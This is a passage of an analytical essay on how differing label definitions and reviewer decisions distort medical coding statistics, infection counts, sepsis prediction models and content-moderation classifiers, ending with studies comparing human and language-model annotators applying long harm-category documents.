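The CMS and NCHS guidelines that took effect on 1 October 2026 still require coders to enter accidental intent when the intent is unknown or unspecified. A new index entry for firearms could override this general rule, because the classification outranks the guidelines, but the available evidence suggests that this has not happened. A third-party copy of the code list from June 2026 still put an unspecified gunshot wound under accidental discharge (*W34.00*) and reserved "undetermined" (*Y24*) for records that specifically document it. However, the proposals concerned the index, which is separate from the code list.

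### Urosepsis in Alberta

A coder can also choose a label that the doctor did not mean, even when the doctor's wording is clear. The Alberta coders' software led them to the same code for "urosepsis" as for an ordinary urinary tract infection. After talking to physicians, a coordinator realised that they used "urosepsis" to mean a urinary infection together with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

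Lucyk and colleagues found that two sites handled this in opposite ways. One told its coders to enter sepsis as the main diagnosis, so that the data would reflect these patients' longer stays and costlier care. The coordinator at the other told coders to keep entering a urinary tract infection, saying that a doctor who meant sepsis had "better say sepsis".

Both answers are defensible. The first site followed what the doctors meant, and the second followed what they wrote, as coding rules generally require. But patients with the same illness and the same note were given different main diagnoses at the two sites, so an analyst comparing them would think that one site treated more sepsis. Talking to the doctors revealed the mismatch, but each site then settled it in its own way. Lucyk and colleagues do not report how many patients this affected.

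The interviews contain smaller examples of the same thing. A coder who had worked in both Calgary and Edmonton said that only the Calgary site coded intravenous antibiotics. Another coder always recorded a history of smoking, although this was optional, "just because I'm an avid non-smoker".

### Official definitions that conflict

The Alberta sites at least had one national standard. For infections that patients catch in hospital, governments have published definitions that contradict each other.

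In *The Impact of Differences in Surveillance Definitions*, Levi, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) applied two definitions of a catheter-associated urinary tract infection to 644 patients with positive urine cultures at an Israeli hospital in 2017. One definition came from Israel's health ministry and the other from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Of these patients, 135 met both definitions, 41 met only the Israeli one, and 11 met only the American one. Agreement between the definitions was respectable (a kappa of about 0.79), but the hospital's infection count would be a fifth higher under the Israeli definition.

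The most common reason for an Israeli-only case was an unusual rule about treatment. The ministry counted patients who had bacteria in their urine but no symptoms if a doctor had given them certain antibiotics and had no other reason to. The doctor's decision therefore became part of the evidence for the label. A hospital that stopped giving these patients antibiotics would report fewer infections even if just as many patients had bacteria in their urine.

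Levi and colleagues know of no medical reason for the difference. They say that different people wrote the Israeli criteria and chose not to copy the CDC's. They recommend that Israel adopt the American definition so that its hospitals can compare themselves with others, but do not claim that it is better. In 2017 the CDC's definition excluded patients over 65 without a catheter whose only symptom was fever, which kept 34 of the Israeli hospital's patients out of the American count. The CDC dropped that restriction in 2021.

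A comparison in Serbia found much less agreement. The country was about to move from American to European definitions, and Djuric, Markovic-Denic and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement between CDC/NHSN surveillance definitions and ECDC criteria*, applied both to 406 intensive care patients in Belgrade. Of the 33 catheter-linked infections that met at least one definition, 8 met both, 23 met only the American and 2 met only the European. Kappa was −0.01, which means agreement was no better than chance.

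Yet both sets of rules identified the same 38 primary bloodstream infections, meaning those that had not spread from an infection elsewhere in the body. Kappa for these was 1.00. The rules differed on when to attribute the infections to the catheter. The American definition requires only that a catheter had been in a large vein for more than two days, while the European one requires clinical or laboratory evidence that the catheter was the source. The American category, "central line-associated", therefore produced three times as many cases as the European one, "catheter-related", a difference that would be hard to guess from the names alone.

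The published counts reproduce the kappa of −0.01 if the calculation covers only 38 infections. Across all 406 patients, the same counts give about 0.37, because the definitions agree on the hundreds of people who had no such infection. A hospital manager would learn more from the totals, which are 31 catheter infections by the American definition and 10 by the European.

Individual doctors also differ. Kondapi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-rater agreement of CAUTI (catheter-associated urinary tract infections) diagnosis*, asked six infectious disease doctors, three of them still in specialist training, to review the same 50 patients. The share each doctor diagnosed with a catheter infection ranged from 8 to 32 percent. All the patients had abnormal urinary anatomy, which makes the diagnosis harder, so the range would probably be narrower in an ordinary ward.

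### How often people agree on a code

In many emergency departments, the staff who treat the patient also choose the code. Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, examined 300 visits to the four public emergency departments in Tasmania, where doctors, nurses and physiotherapists can all assign the main diagnosis. An emergency physician and a nursing research fellow independently graded each code, and they gave the same grade in 208 cases. Kappa was 0.52. (The separate kappas for the four hospitals were all higher, between 0.65 and 0.71, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure.)

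Tran and colleagues report that 66.8 percent of the codes were accurate, a figure based on the 208 cases on which the two reviewers agreed and excluding the 92 on which they disagreed. Both reviewers called the code correct in 139 of the 300 cases, or 46 percent. If every disputed code were counted as correct, accuracy across all 300 cases would be 77 percent.

Among the 208 codes, the reviewers found 9 that were incorrect and 33 that were acceptable but too general for research or planning. The two reviewers drew the line between these grades differently. The physician called 36 codes incorrect and 42 too general, while the research fellow called 12 incorrect and 73 too general. Tran and colleagues suggest that the fellow's experience of using such data for audits and research may partly explain this. If so, each reviewer judged the codes by the use they would make of them, and a vague code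 that is good enough for treating a patient can be useless for finding that patient in a database.

Coding by trained specialists seems to be more consistent. Tran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which professional coders were accurate 82 to 87 percent of the time. Studies in the same literature found accuracies between 81 and 97 percent for emergency clinicians, so the Tasmanian result may reflect the local code list and the grading as much as who did the coding.

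An older French study shows how little experts can agree when a classification is very detailed. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008) sent 100 patients' records to senior doctors in other hospitals, two for each record, and compared their codes with those of the doctor who had treated the patient. Both outside doctors chose the original main diagnosis in 34 percent of cases, and neither did in 31 percent. Only 18 percent of the codes were chosen by all three doctors, and kappa was 0.26. The outside doctors had attended the same training and read the same summary, but the guidelines they used recommended 662 different codes.

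Agreement was much better on broader categories. When Misset and colleagues grouped all the codes for septicaemia (infection of the blood), kappa between pairs of doctors rose to between 0.69 and 0.77. Many of the doctors had presumably recognised the same illness but picked different varieties of it. That disagreement would be a problem for a researcher studying one variety, but not for a health department that only counts cases of septicaemia.

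### What the errors change

The firearm errors distort national figures on the causes of gun injuries. In a national sample of emergency visits from 2016, hospitals recorded half of firearm injuries as accidents and 43 percent as assaults. Miller and colleagues cite estimates from more credible sources that put accidents below 20 percent and assaults above 70. A health department that relied on the hospital codes might spend heavily on safe storage and gun locks, which do little to protect people from being shot in a robbery. North Carolina already has a storage campaign, and Snyder and colleagues expect their findings to help guide its messages.

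The codes also misrepresent who the victims of accidental shootings are. Black patients made up 32 percent of those whom coders recorded as accident victims, but 14 percent of those whom the researchers considered accident victims. If a researcher used the codes to study accidental shootings, more than half the patients in the study would have been assaulted, and a model trained on the same codes would learn to label some assaults as accidents.

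Many countries publish infection counts and tie part of a hospital's payment to them, so the counts affect a hospital's income and reputation. An Israeli hospital could look worse than an American one only because Israel's health ministry uses a broader definition. The definition also affects what a hospital does about infections. Levi and colleagues point out that hospitals should respond to bacteria without symptoms by using antibiotics more carefully, and to true catheter infections by handling catheters better. Staff who see only the combined count can't tell which change they need.

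Changing the definition can also create a false trend. In the Belgrade data, switching from the American to the European rules raised the total infection count from 107 to 141, although the count of catheter-linked bloodstream infections fell. Serbia made the switch in January 2018, and Djuric and colleagues warned that the expected increase would not mean its hospitals had become less safe.

Ordinary diagnosis codes determine much of a hospital's income in systems that pay by type of case. In France, the main diagnosis, on which the three doctors often differed, helps to set the payment. Misset and colleagues cite another study in which errors affected up to 46 percent of intensive care cases and led to a financial loss of 18.4 percent. Linking codes to payment therefore does not guarantee careful coding, but it gives a hospital a reason to look for errors that lose it money. The hospital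 has no such reason to look for assaults recorded as accidents, because nobody there loses anything from that error.

### Where the comparison with moderation fails

A coder usually labels a patient after clinicians have made the important decisions. The surgeon treats the bullet wound the same way whatever the coder later enters, so a wrong code mainly harms people who rely on the statistics. On a platform, the label can determine whether anybody reads a message and what happens to its sender. Coders in these studies also worked without a classifier's suggestion on the screen, so we can't learn from their errors how reviewers respond to a flag.

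Hospitals can also improve the material that coders work from. The coordinator who wanted doctors to write "sepsis" was talking about colleagues, and a hospital can train them or give them a better form. A platform cannot train people who send threats to write more clearly, and some of them will deliberately word their messages to get around the rules. Moderators have to infer what the sender means from the message, which is a kind of inference that coders mostly have to avoid.

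The firearm label also usually depends on a fact that the police or the patient may be able to establish, namely whether the person who fired meant to shoot somebody. More investigation would not settle whether the player's joke belongs under "threat", because everyone already agrees about what happened and the dispute is over the definition. Catheter infections are closer to the joke, since the Belgrade doctors could agree that a patient had a bloodstream infection and still need a convention for when to attribute it to the catheter. Miller's 28 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many flags a moderation team would get wrong.

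The two fields also differ in how they change their definitions. Anyone can read the American coding guidelines and propose a change to the classification at a public meeting. Moderators' guidelines are often confidential, and a platform can rewrite them within weeks. Public rules let people compare hospitals and years, and find out exactly which instruction a coder was following. But they are slow to correct. The committee first heard the proposal about firearm injuries in March 2023, and three and a half years later the guidelines still told coders to assume an accident.

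## What happens when reviewers' decisions become training data

Changing an American injury code takes years, but a platform can retrain its classifier whenever it has enough new labels. Reviewers' decisions are an attractive source of labels because the platform has already paid for them. Each flag a reviewer upholds becomes a positive example, and each flag a reviewer dismisses becomes a negative one. But reviewers sometimes dismiss flags for reasons other than classifier error.

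### Three reasons to dismiss a flag

Suppose the review tool on the invented platform has only two buttons, "uphold" and "dismiss". A reviewer dismisses the flags on these three messages:

| Flagged message | Reviewer's reason | A threat to the builders? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist writes, "This hill is going to kill me" | Nobody is threatening anyone | No | Correct the label and retrain |
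| A player jokes that he will kill a friend tonight | Only credible threats count | Yes | Decide which definition to use |
| A man threatens his former partner from an account that the platform has since banned | It is a threat, but the sender is already gone | Yes | Keep the label and record that no action was needed |

The database stores the same word for all three dismissals. Builders who use every dismissal as a negative example will fix a real mistake about the cyclist. But they will also adopt the reviewers' definition of a threat without discussing it, and teach the classifier that the man's message is harmless, though both groups consider it a threat. A dismissal may also mean that the reviewer was in a hurry, lacked the context or wanted to spare a player a suspension.

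Guidelines sometimes tell reviewers to leave up material that fits the label. TSPA's *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success* gives a sample rule under which a video containing hate speech stays up if its caption condemns it, so the moderator correctly chooses "allow". If the builders train a classifier on the video and the decision but leave out the caption, it will learn to classify the speech as acceptable. Under another sample rule, a user's profile stays up as long as less than 30 percent of the recent posts break the rules, so an "allow" decision on a profile reveals little about whether any single post breaks them.

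### A precision of 40 percent

Reviewers on the hypothetical platform uphold only 200 of the classifier's 500 flags, so its measured precision is 40 percent, even though all 500 flags fit the builders' definition.

An engineer who takes the 40 percent at face value may raise the threshold for flagging. But the scores may not reflect credibility. If they don't, cutting the number of flags from 500 to 250 would also cut the number that reviewers uphold from about 200 to about 100. Precision would still be 40 percent, and reviewers would no longer see about 100 messages they consider threats.

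The engineer could instead retrain the classifier on the reviewers' labels. Let *p* be the share of posts that the builders call threats, *a* the share of those that reviewers reject, and *b* the share of the builders' non-threats that reviewers call threats. The share of positive labels in the new data is then

observed rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

With p = 0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.02, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, which matches the 210 posts in 1,000 that a reviewer calls threats. The rate alone can't be used to detect disagreement, because it would also be 0.21 if the two groups agreed perfectly and 21 percent of posts were threats. A builder who saw it fall from 0.5 might therefore conclude that players were making fewer threats.

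Ordinary feedback can't supply *b*, because reviewers never see the 10 posts that only they would call threats. Those posts stay in the data as negatives, and the observed rate is 0.20.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The same values of *a* and *b* can have very different effects on a retrained classifier. Suppose first that reviewers share the builders' definition but are so rushed that they dismiss 60 percent of threats at random, whatever the messages say, and uphold 2 percent of harmless posts by accident. If *q* is the probability that the builders would call a given message a threat, the probability that its new label is positive is

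b + (1 − a − b)q = 0.02 + 0.38q.

A message that is certainly a threat has a 40 percent chance of a positive label, and one that is certainly not a threat has a 2 percent chance. With enough examples, the classifier would still rank messages in the builders' order, because a higher *q* always means a higher score. It would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5, but an engineer could fix that by choosing a threshold between 0.02 and 0.4. More feedback would also help, since random mistakes average out.

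Suppose the reviewers consistently dismiss jokes and uphold credible threats. The new labels for jokes are nearly all negative, so the classifier learns to score jokes about as low as ordinary chat. No threshold would then recover the builders' definition, and more feedback would only fit the classifier more closely to the reviewers' definition.

That is a good result if the platform wants the reviewers' definition. But reviewers may have judged credibility from an earlier conversation that the classifier never receives. The classifier would then have to learn whatever in the text tends to go with a dismissal, such as words about the game, so it might miss a threat that a man sends his former partner in a game's chat.

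Builders often add new labels to an old training set instead of replacing it. Jokes would then be labelled as threats in the old data but not in the new. With equal numbers of each, the classifier would give a typical joke a score of about 0.5. Small differences in wording would decide whether it flagged the message, so its decisions would not consistently follow either group's definition.

Retraining also changes what reviewers see. Once the classifier stops flagging jokes, reviewers no longer receive them, and measured precision rises towards 100 percent. If dropping the jokes was a mistake, perhaps because some came from players bullying a classmate, the review records would contain no sign of it.

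### When only one label is recorded

Training data can be inaccurate even when everyone agrees on the definitions. A post may break several rules, but many review tools store only one. TSPA recommends a hierarchy of violations, so that a moderator who finds several kinds of bullying in one post knows which to record. It says the choice matters because companies use the totals for each violation type to decide where to invest, and because they sometimes train classifiers on enforcement decisions, which then have to be accurate for each type.

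Suppose the invented platform ranks threats above insults. Of 1,000 insulting messages, 200 also contain a threat, so reviewers correctly record 200 threats and 800 insults. If the builders train an insult detector on these records and treat every message without an "insult" label as a negative example, a fifth of the real insults will have the wrong label. All of these errors are insults that come with threats, so the detector will learn that violent language is a sign that a message is *not* insulting.

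The builders can avoid this by leaving those 200 messages out of the insult detector's training set, since they can't tell from a "threat" label whether a lower-ranked label would also fit. To do so, they need to know the hierarchy and when it last changed. TSPA adds that such detail may not be a priority for every classifier. A classifier that only has to find bullying of any kind would be unaffected, since all 1,000 messages count as bullying.

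The design of the review tool also affects the labels. In what TSPA calls a "decision first" tool, the reviewer starts by choosing an action, such as "delete". In an "information first" tool, the reviewer only records what the post contains, and software determines the action. An information-first tool would keep the label on the man's message even though the platform had nothing left to do about it. TSPA expects this design to be more precise if the options are detailed, but also slower and more expensive. It may also produce stricter labels, since Balagopalan and colleagues' participants found more violations when they described features than when they judged whether something broke a rule.

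### Forms that ask for a reason

Some hospital software already asks clinicians why they are dismissing an alert. According to *Why do users override alerts?*, clinicians do not accept about 90 percent of alerts, sometimes for good reasons such as poor timing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert warning that nobody has verified a new patient's home medications. It appears if a doctor starts on the list before the pharmacist has finished. The doctor can dismiss the alert knowing it is true, but a model trained on that dismissal would learn that the list had been verified.

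The form in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* separates some of these reasons. The alert concerned high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times.

| Reason for overriding | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
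| Will order different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

In 650 of the 742 cases, the doctor planned to check something or talk to the patient first. A doctor who wants to repeat the measurement may doubt the alert, while one who plans to discuss it with the patient probably accepts it. Doctors could also ask for a reminder at the next visit, which they did 182 times, so they could postpone without appearing to refuse. But none of the named reasons was that the alert was wrong, so doctors who disagreed with its recommendation had to choose something else and explain in a comment, as some did.

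A menu of reasons is of little use if people don't fill it in properly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where staff had eleven reasons to choose from. Staff gave no reason for 37.7 percent of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3 percent, which records who made the decision but not why. Of the few comments they typed, 68 percent were nonsense such as "CCCC".

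Moderators with 15 or 20 seconds per item would probably do much the same with a long menu. A platform could instead ask for a reason on a small random sample of dismissals and allow extra time for those. The hospital studies show what people enter in such forms, but not whether a classifier trained on the answers would be better.

### New labels for the same prompts

Ferrao and colleagues tested directly how much the source of the labels matters. Six students relabelled difficult chatbot prompts from an existing data set and changed the label on 27.5 percent of them. Ferrao and colleagues then trained a classifier on the prompts with the original labels and again with the students' labels, changing nothing else. The average F1 score rose from 0.800 to 0.811. It reached 0.822 when the training data also included the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user was trying to do.

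Changing more than a quarter of the labels raised the score only slightly. The changes went in both directions in similar numbers, so the classifier did not learn a consistently broader or narrower idea of harm. Some of the gain could be luck. The paper gives no margin of error for this comparison, but the 95 percent interval for a related model's average score runs from 0.807 to 0.830. The test sets had their own reference labels, so a higher score means that the students' reading was closer to the test makers'. On a platform whose reference labels came from its builders, training on reviewers' narrower labels would lower the score.

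The descriptions of intent improved the score as much as the new labels did, which suggests that builders would gain from knowing why a reviewer chose a label. A model cannot reliably supply that reason afterwards. In this experiment, a larger "teacher" model was given each correct label and wrote an explanation leading to it, and the classifier learned from both. Ferrao and colleagues warn against treating these explanations as a faithful account of the teacher's own reasoning. If a platform gave such a teacher the decision to dismiss the man's threat, the teacher would presumably write a plausible argument that the message was harmless.

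### A classifier trained on researchers' labels

Hospital billing codes often record shootings as accidents when they were assaults. In *Classifying Firearm Injury Intent in Electronic Hospital Records Using Natural Language Processing*, MacPhaul, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to identify intent more accurately by training a classifier on their own reading of the records instead of on the codes. The team, which included some of the researchers who had measured the coding errors, read 1,915 cases from Boston and 769 from Seattle.

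The software first finds sentences containing key terms. It then applies hand-written rules, such as those about who fired the gun, and a statistical model uses the results to choose the most probable intent. The researchers developed the software on 80 percent of the Boston cases and tested it on the rest, as well as on Seattle cases that were not used in its development.

| | Boston codes | Boston classifier | Seattle codes | Seattle classifier |
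|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "accident" labels that were right | 26% | 73% | 43% | 62% |
| Share of accidents found | 87% | 83% | 87% | 66% |
| Share of "assault" labels that were right | 89% | 89% | 97% | 87% |
| Share of assaults found | 70% | 91% | 70% | 89% |

In Boston this is a large improvement with almost no downside. In Seattle the classifier found many more assaults than the coders did, but it also missed more accidents and applied the "assault" label wrongly more often. After it was retrained on Seattle records, 84 percent of its "accident" labels were right. In both cities it was much worse than the coders at recognising shootings by police, because it had very few examples to learn from.

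The training labels and the reference labels both came from the researchers' reading, so the classifier, unlike the coders, had learned the standard they used to judge it. Some of the coders' "errors" in Seattle were also correct under the rule that makes "accident" the default. That rule explains less in Boston, where the records went back to 2000, long before it existed. MacPhaul and colleagues did not train the same software on the billing codes, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from better labels.

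They suggest that hospitals without the expertise to retrain the classifier could have people reread only the cases where it disagrees with the billing code. On a platform, this would mean looking at a post again before using a reviewer's dismissal of it as a correction.

### Epic's sepsis model

A widely used hospital model shows what can happen when training labels come from the decisions of the people the model is meant to help. Epic Systems sells patient record software to many American hospitals. Its original sepsis model, which a Colorado hospital group licensed in 2017, gave each patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100, and hospitals could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

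To train the model, Epic had to decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company used the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model at Michigan, said that this amounted to predicting which cases clinicians would notice and when. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would have entered the data as a negative example.

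NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* likewise describes Epic's definition of sepsis as based on treatment and care. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) says instead that Epic used lactic acid values. But the study it cites for this, Bennett, Russell and colleagues' *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), used diagnosis codes and mentions lactate tests only when discussing how early the model gave its warnings.

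Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, tested the model at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan team's *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) used stricter clinical criteria, excluded scores that came too late, and found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Singh nevertheless said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis.

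Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing mattered. They applied one definition of sepsis to 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
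| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before clinicians ordered relevant tests or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model was no better than chance. The labels were one cause. Another was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Hospitals also have less information about patients early in their stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders got worse too, though by less, falling from 0.60 to 0.51.

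A moderation classifier could fail in the same way. If it learned from reviewers' decisions and its inputs included earlier warnings to the sender, it might predict those decisions very well but find few threats that reviewers had not already noticed.

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022. The company also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. Counting only scores from before clinicians had acted lowered the new version's AUCs slightly, to between 0.80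 and 0.90. But at a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The new labels probably helped, but Epic had also switched to a different kind of model and let each hospital train it on local records, so the study cannot separate these effects. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

The result also depends on which definition the test uses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. It counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under the consensus definition, 3,881 under one for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. The new model, which the hospitals had trained on the consensus definition, had AUCs of 0.89,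 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, so it did best on the Medicare-based definition.

The consensus definition of sepsis, as researchers apply it to hospital records, still depends on clinicians' decisions. A patient counts as a case only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so untreated cases are still missing from the labels. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order both, which may make the patient count as a case and the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four systems did not change after the new model arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the model's scores for almost six months without showing them to clinicians.

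## Whether better documentation closes the gap

Giving classifier builders and frontline reviewers the same well-written document may not stop them from defining a label differently, because people can misread a clear rule, forget it or disagree with it.

### What the document needs to contain

On the invented platform, a usable document for the label "threat" might look like this:

| Part | Entry for "threat" |
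|---|---|
| Scope | One message, read together with the ten before it |
| Required elements | A real target, harm that the sender states or implies, and some sign that the sender means it |
| Exclusions | Jokes about the game, song lyrics, a victim quoting a threat |
| Borderline examples | "I know where your son goes to school" is a threat from a stranger, but not from a parent arranging a lift |
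| Missing information | If the earlier messages are unavailable, choose "cannot tell" and pass the case on |
| Intended action | Remove the message; use the urgent queue if it names a time or place |
| Version | 3.2, in force from 1 December 2026, with a list of changes |

Whoever wrote this had to choose between the two groups' definitions, and chose the reviewers'.

Real templates contain most of these parts but seldom all of them. Berlin and Swanda write a ten-part document for each category at Cisco, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It has a version number, rulings on neighbouring categories and worked examples. It also lists three required elements, which the reader checks in order: a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. In doubtful cases, the reader should flag only if all three are unambiguously present. A reader who can't tell whether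 the target is real therefore does not flag the conversation, much as American hospital coders enter "accident" when the record does not mention intent.

None of the ten parts covers what a reviewer should do once the label applies, but TSPA's model guidelines pair each finding with an action. For instance, a reviewer who finds nudity in a photo of a minor deletes the photo and escalates the case. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (2021) recommends a change log, a trial with a few annotators before the main work, and a "can't answer" option.

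The best-known documentation standards for data sets help researchers decide whether to reuse a data set. A datasheet records why somebody collected the data, what it contains, how they labelled it and what it is suitable for. A data statement concentrates on the language in the data and the backgrounds of its speakers and annotators. CrowdWorkSheets add how the annotation task was framed, who did it and under what conditions. A company could complete all three without deciding whether a label covers jokes between friends. A newer checklist, in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), is more relevant here because it records whether annotators' guidelines included instructions, rubrics and examples, but a completed checklist would not show that reviewers had the same guidelines.

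Documentation also often omits what the labels are for. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one expert reported that annotators often say they could do better work if they knew what they were helping to train. Another said requirements pass through several parties before reaching the annotators, who often never learn the purpose.

### How often anyone can read the instructions

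Users of a data set can check how it defines a label only if they can read the annotators' instructions. An early audit, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), examined machine-learning papers based on Twitter data. Of 74 papers whose researchers had collected new human labels, 32 (43 percent) reported giving annotators definitions or examples, and 35 gave no information about instructions. The lead researcher's next audit, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), covered a wider range of sciences and had similar results. Of 45 papers with new human labels, 21 reported definitions or examples, and only 7 gave any details of annotator training.

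These figures count papers that mention instructions, whether or not they publish them. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers had released guidelines for 34.1 percent of the tasks. The share rose from 20.1 percent in 2018–2021 to 39.8 percent in 2022–2025, but most tasks still had no public guidelines.

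The true share of papers that released their guidelines may be lower, because the keyword search favoured papers that emphasise annotation and the criteria were generous. For example, a broken link to the guidelines still counted as a release. The human checkers also agreed less on guideline availability than on some other details. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model generally documented the annotation less fully than papers that built a data set, even though such evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

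Asking for documentation does not guarantee it. The main language-processing conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it produced a large immediate improvement. Reporting was already improving before the checklist, and it improved more slowly afterwards. In medical imaging, organisers of competitions at the field's largest society fill in a form that explicitly requests the labelling instructions. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) found that 76 percent of recent competitions had not supplied any instructions.

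### Longer text and better examples

Rädsch and colleagues also ran a controlled test of what instructions should contain. They had 864 people, 156 from professional labelling companies and 708 crowdworkers, mark surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Some received a short text, some a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and some the longer text with pictures.

The longer text alone made no significant difference. The longer text with pictures cut the odds of a severe error (an annotation that scored zero against the reference) to 0.37 times the odds with the short text. The improvement came mainly on difficult images. The type of annotator mattered even more, with a professional's odds of a severe error 0.09 times a crowdworker's.

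This seems to conflict with Röttger's experiment, in which a detailed guideline greatly improved agreement, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. Röttger's annotators disagreed about what counts as hate speech, which a written rule can settle. Most people know what a surgical instrument is but may not recognise one in a dark image, and a longer definition does little to help with that. A harm label can involve both problems, so its documentation needs explicit rulings on disputed cases and real examples of hard-to-recognise ones.

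### People and models with the same 300 lines

Berlin and Swanda tested whether people can apply documents as long as theirs. They compared three human annotators with three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), all working from the full documents. Each trio labelled the intent of 392 HarmBench conversations, and the researchers counted how often the members of each trio disagreed.

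| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, the people were divided on 118 of the 392 conversations and the models on 33. For harassment, the counts were nearly the same, at about 17 and 15.

The 118 conversations that divided the annotators may mostly involve the ruling on piracy, which three of the project's four annotators did not apply to the request for a free film. If the 100 similar cases all divided them the same way, and the annotator who flagged those cases was one of the three in the comparison, then only 18 other conversations divided the people, fewer than the 33 that divided the models. The published figures are not enough to confirm this. If it is right, the annotators disagreed mainly because most of them did not regard piracy as a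 crime, and a short reminder might have fixed much of the problem.

Berlin and Swanda identify two systematic errors from the cases where most people disagreed with most models. Annotators chose a single label when several applied, as with the racist note to a classmate, and they reacted to alarming language without checking the required elements. For example, two of four annotators marked a request to write a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although it had no identifiable target and so failed the first test for that label.

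Berlin and Swanda think the documents are too long for annotators to keep in mind, especially since they have to check each conversation against every category. That is plausible, but no group of annotators worked from a shorter document, so we can't tell from the experiment whether 300 lines helped or hindered them. Berlin and Swanda expect that training would reduce the second error. But while a model reads the current version every time, annotators would need retraining whenever a definition changed, which Berlin and Swanda consider too expensive.

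### The 57-fold reduction

The long documents also made models agree with each other more often. Berlin and Swanda had six models label real ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the full document. The largest improvement was between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on harassing intent, where disagreements fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, a factor of 57. The smallest was between Gemini and Opus on hateful content, where they fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

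Some of this improvement comes from the models flagging fewer conversations, which leaves fewer on which their labels can differ. The full documents exclude fiction without a real target, hostility towards the AI and breaches of civil regulations, all of which the models flagged under the short definitions.

The rates also depend heavily on ordinary conversations that nobody would flag. For each category, the sample contained 200 suspected cases and 1,000 others. Because harassment is rare, Berlin and Swanda weighted its suspected cases to represent 0.88 percent of traffic:

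disagreements per 1,000 = 8.8s + 991.2r,

where *s* is the share of suspected cases on which two models disagree and *r* is the share for the rest. A rate of 0.4 works out at about 9 of the 200 suspected cases and none of the others. GPT-5.4 and Opus had a rate of 1.0, which is about 23 of the 200, or more than a tenth. A review queue contains mostly suspected cases, so a reviewer would run into these disagreements far more often than once in a thousand conversations.

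Among the strongest models, 191 disagreements remained across all three categories, counting intent and content separately. In the sample that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, most were ambiguous. Each model cited a real provision of the document, but not the same one. One provision might count the presence of a slur, for example, while another exempted educational discussion. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Adding a ruling for each case would help, but any new ruling can conflict with an old one.

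### Agreement with the wrong people

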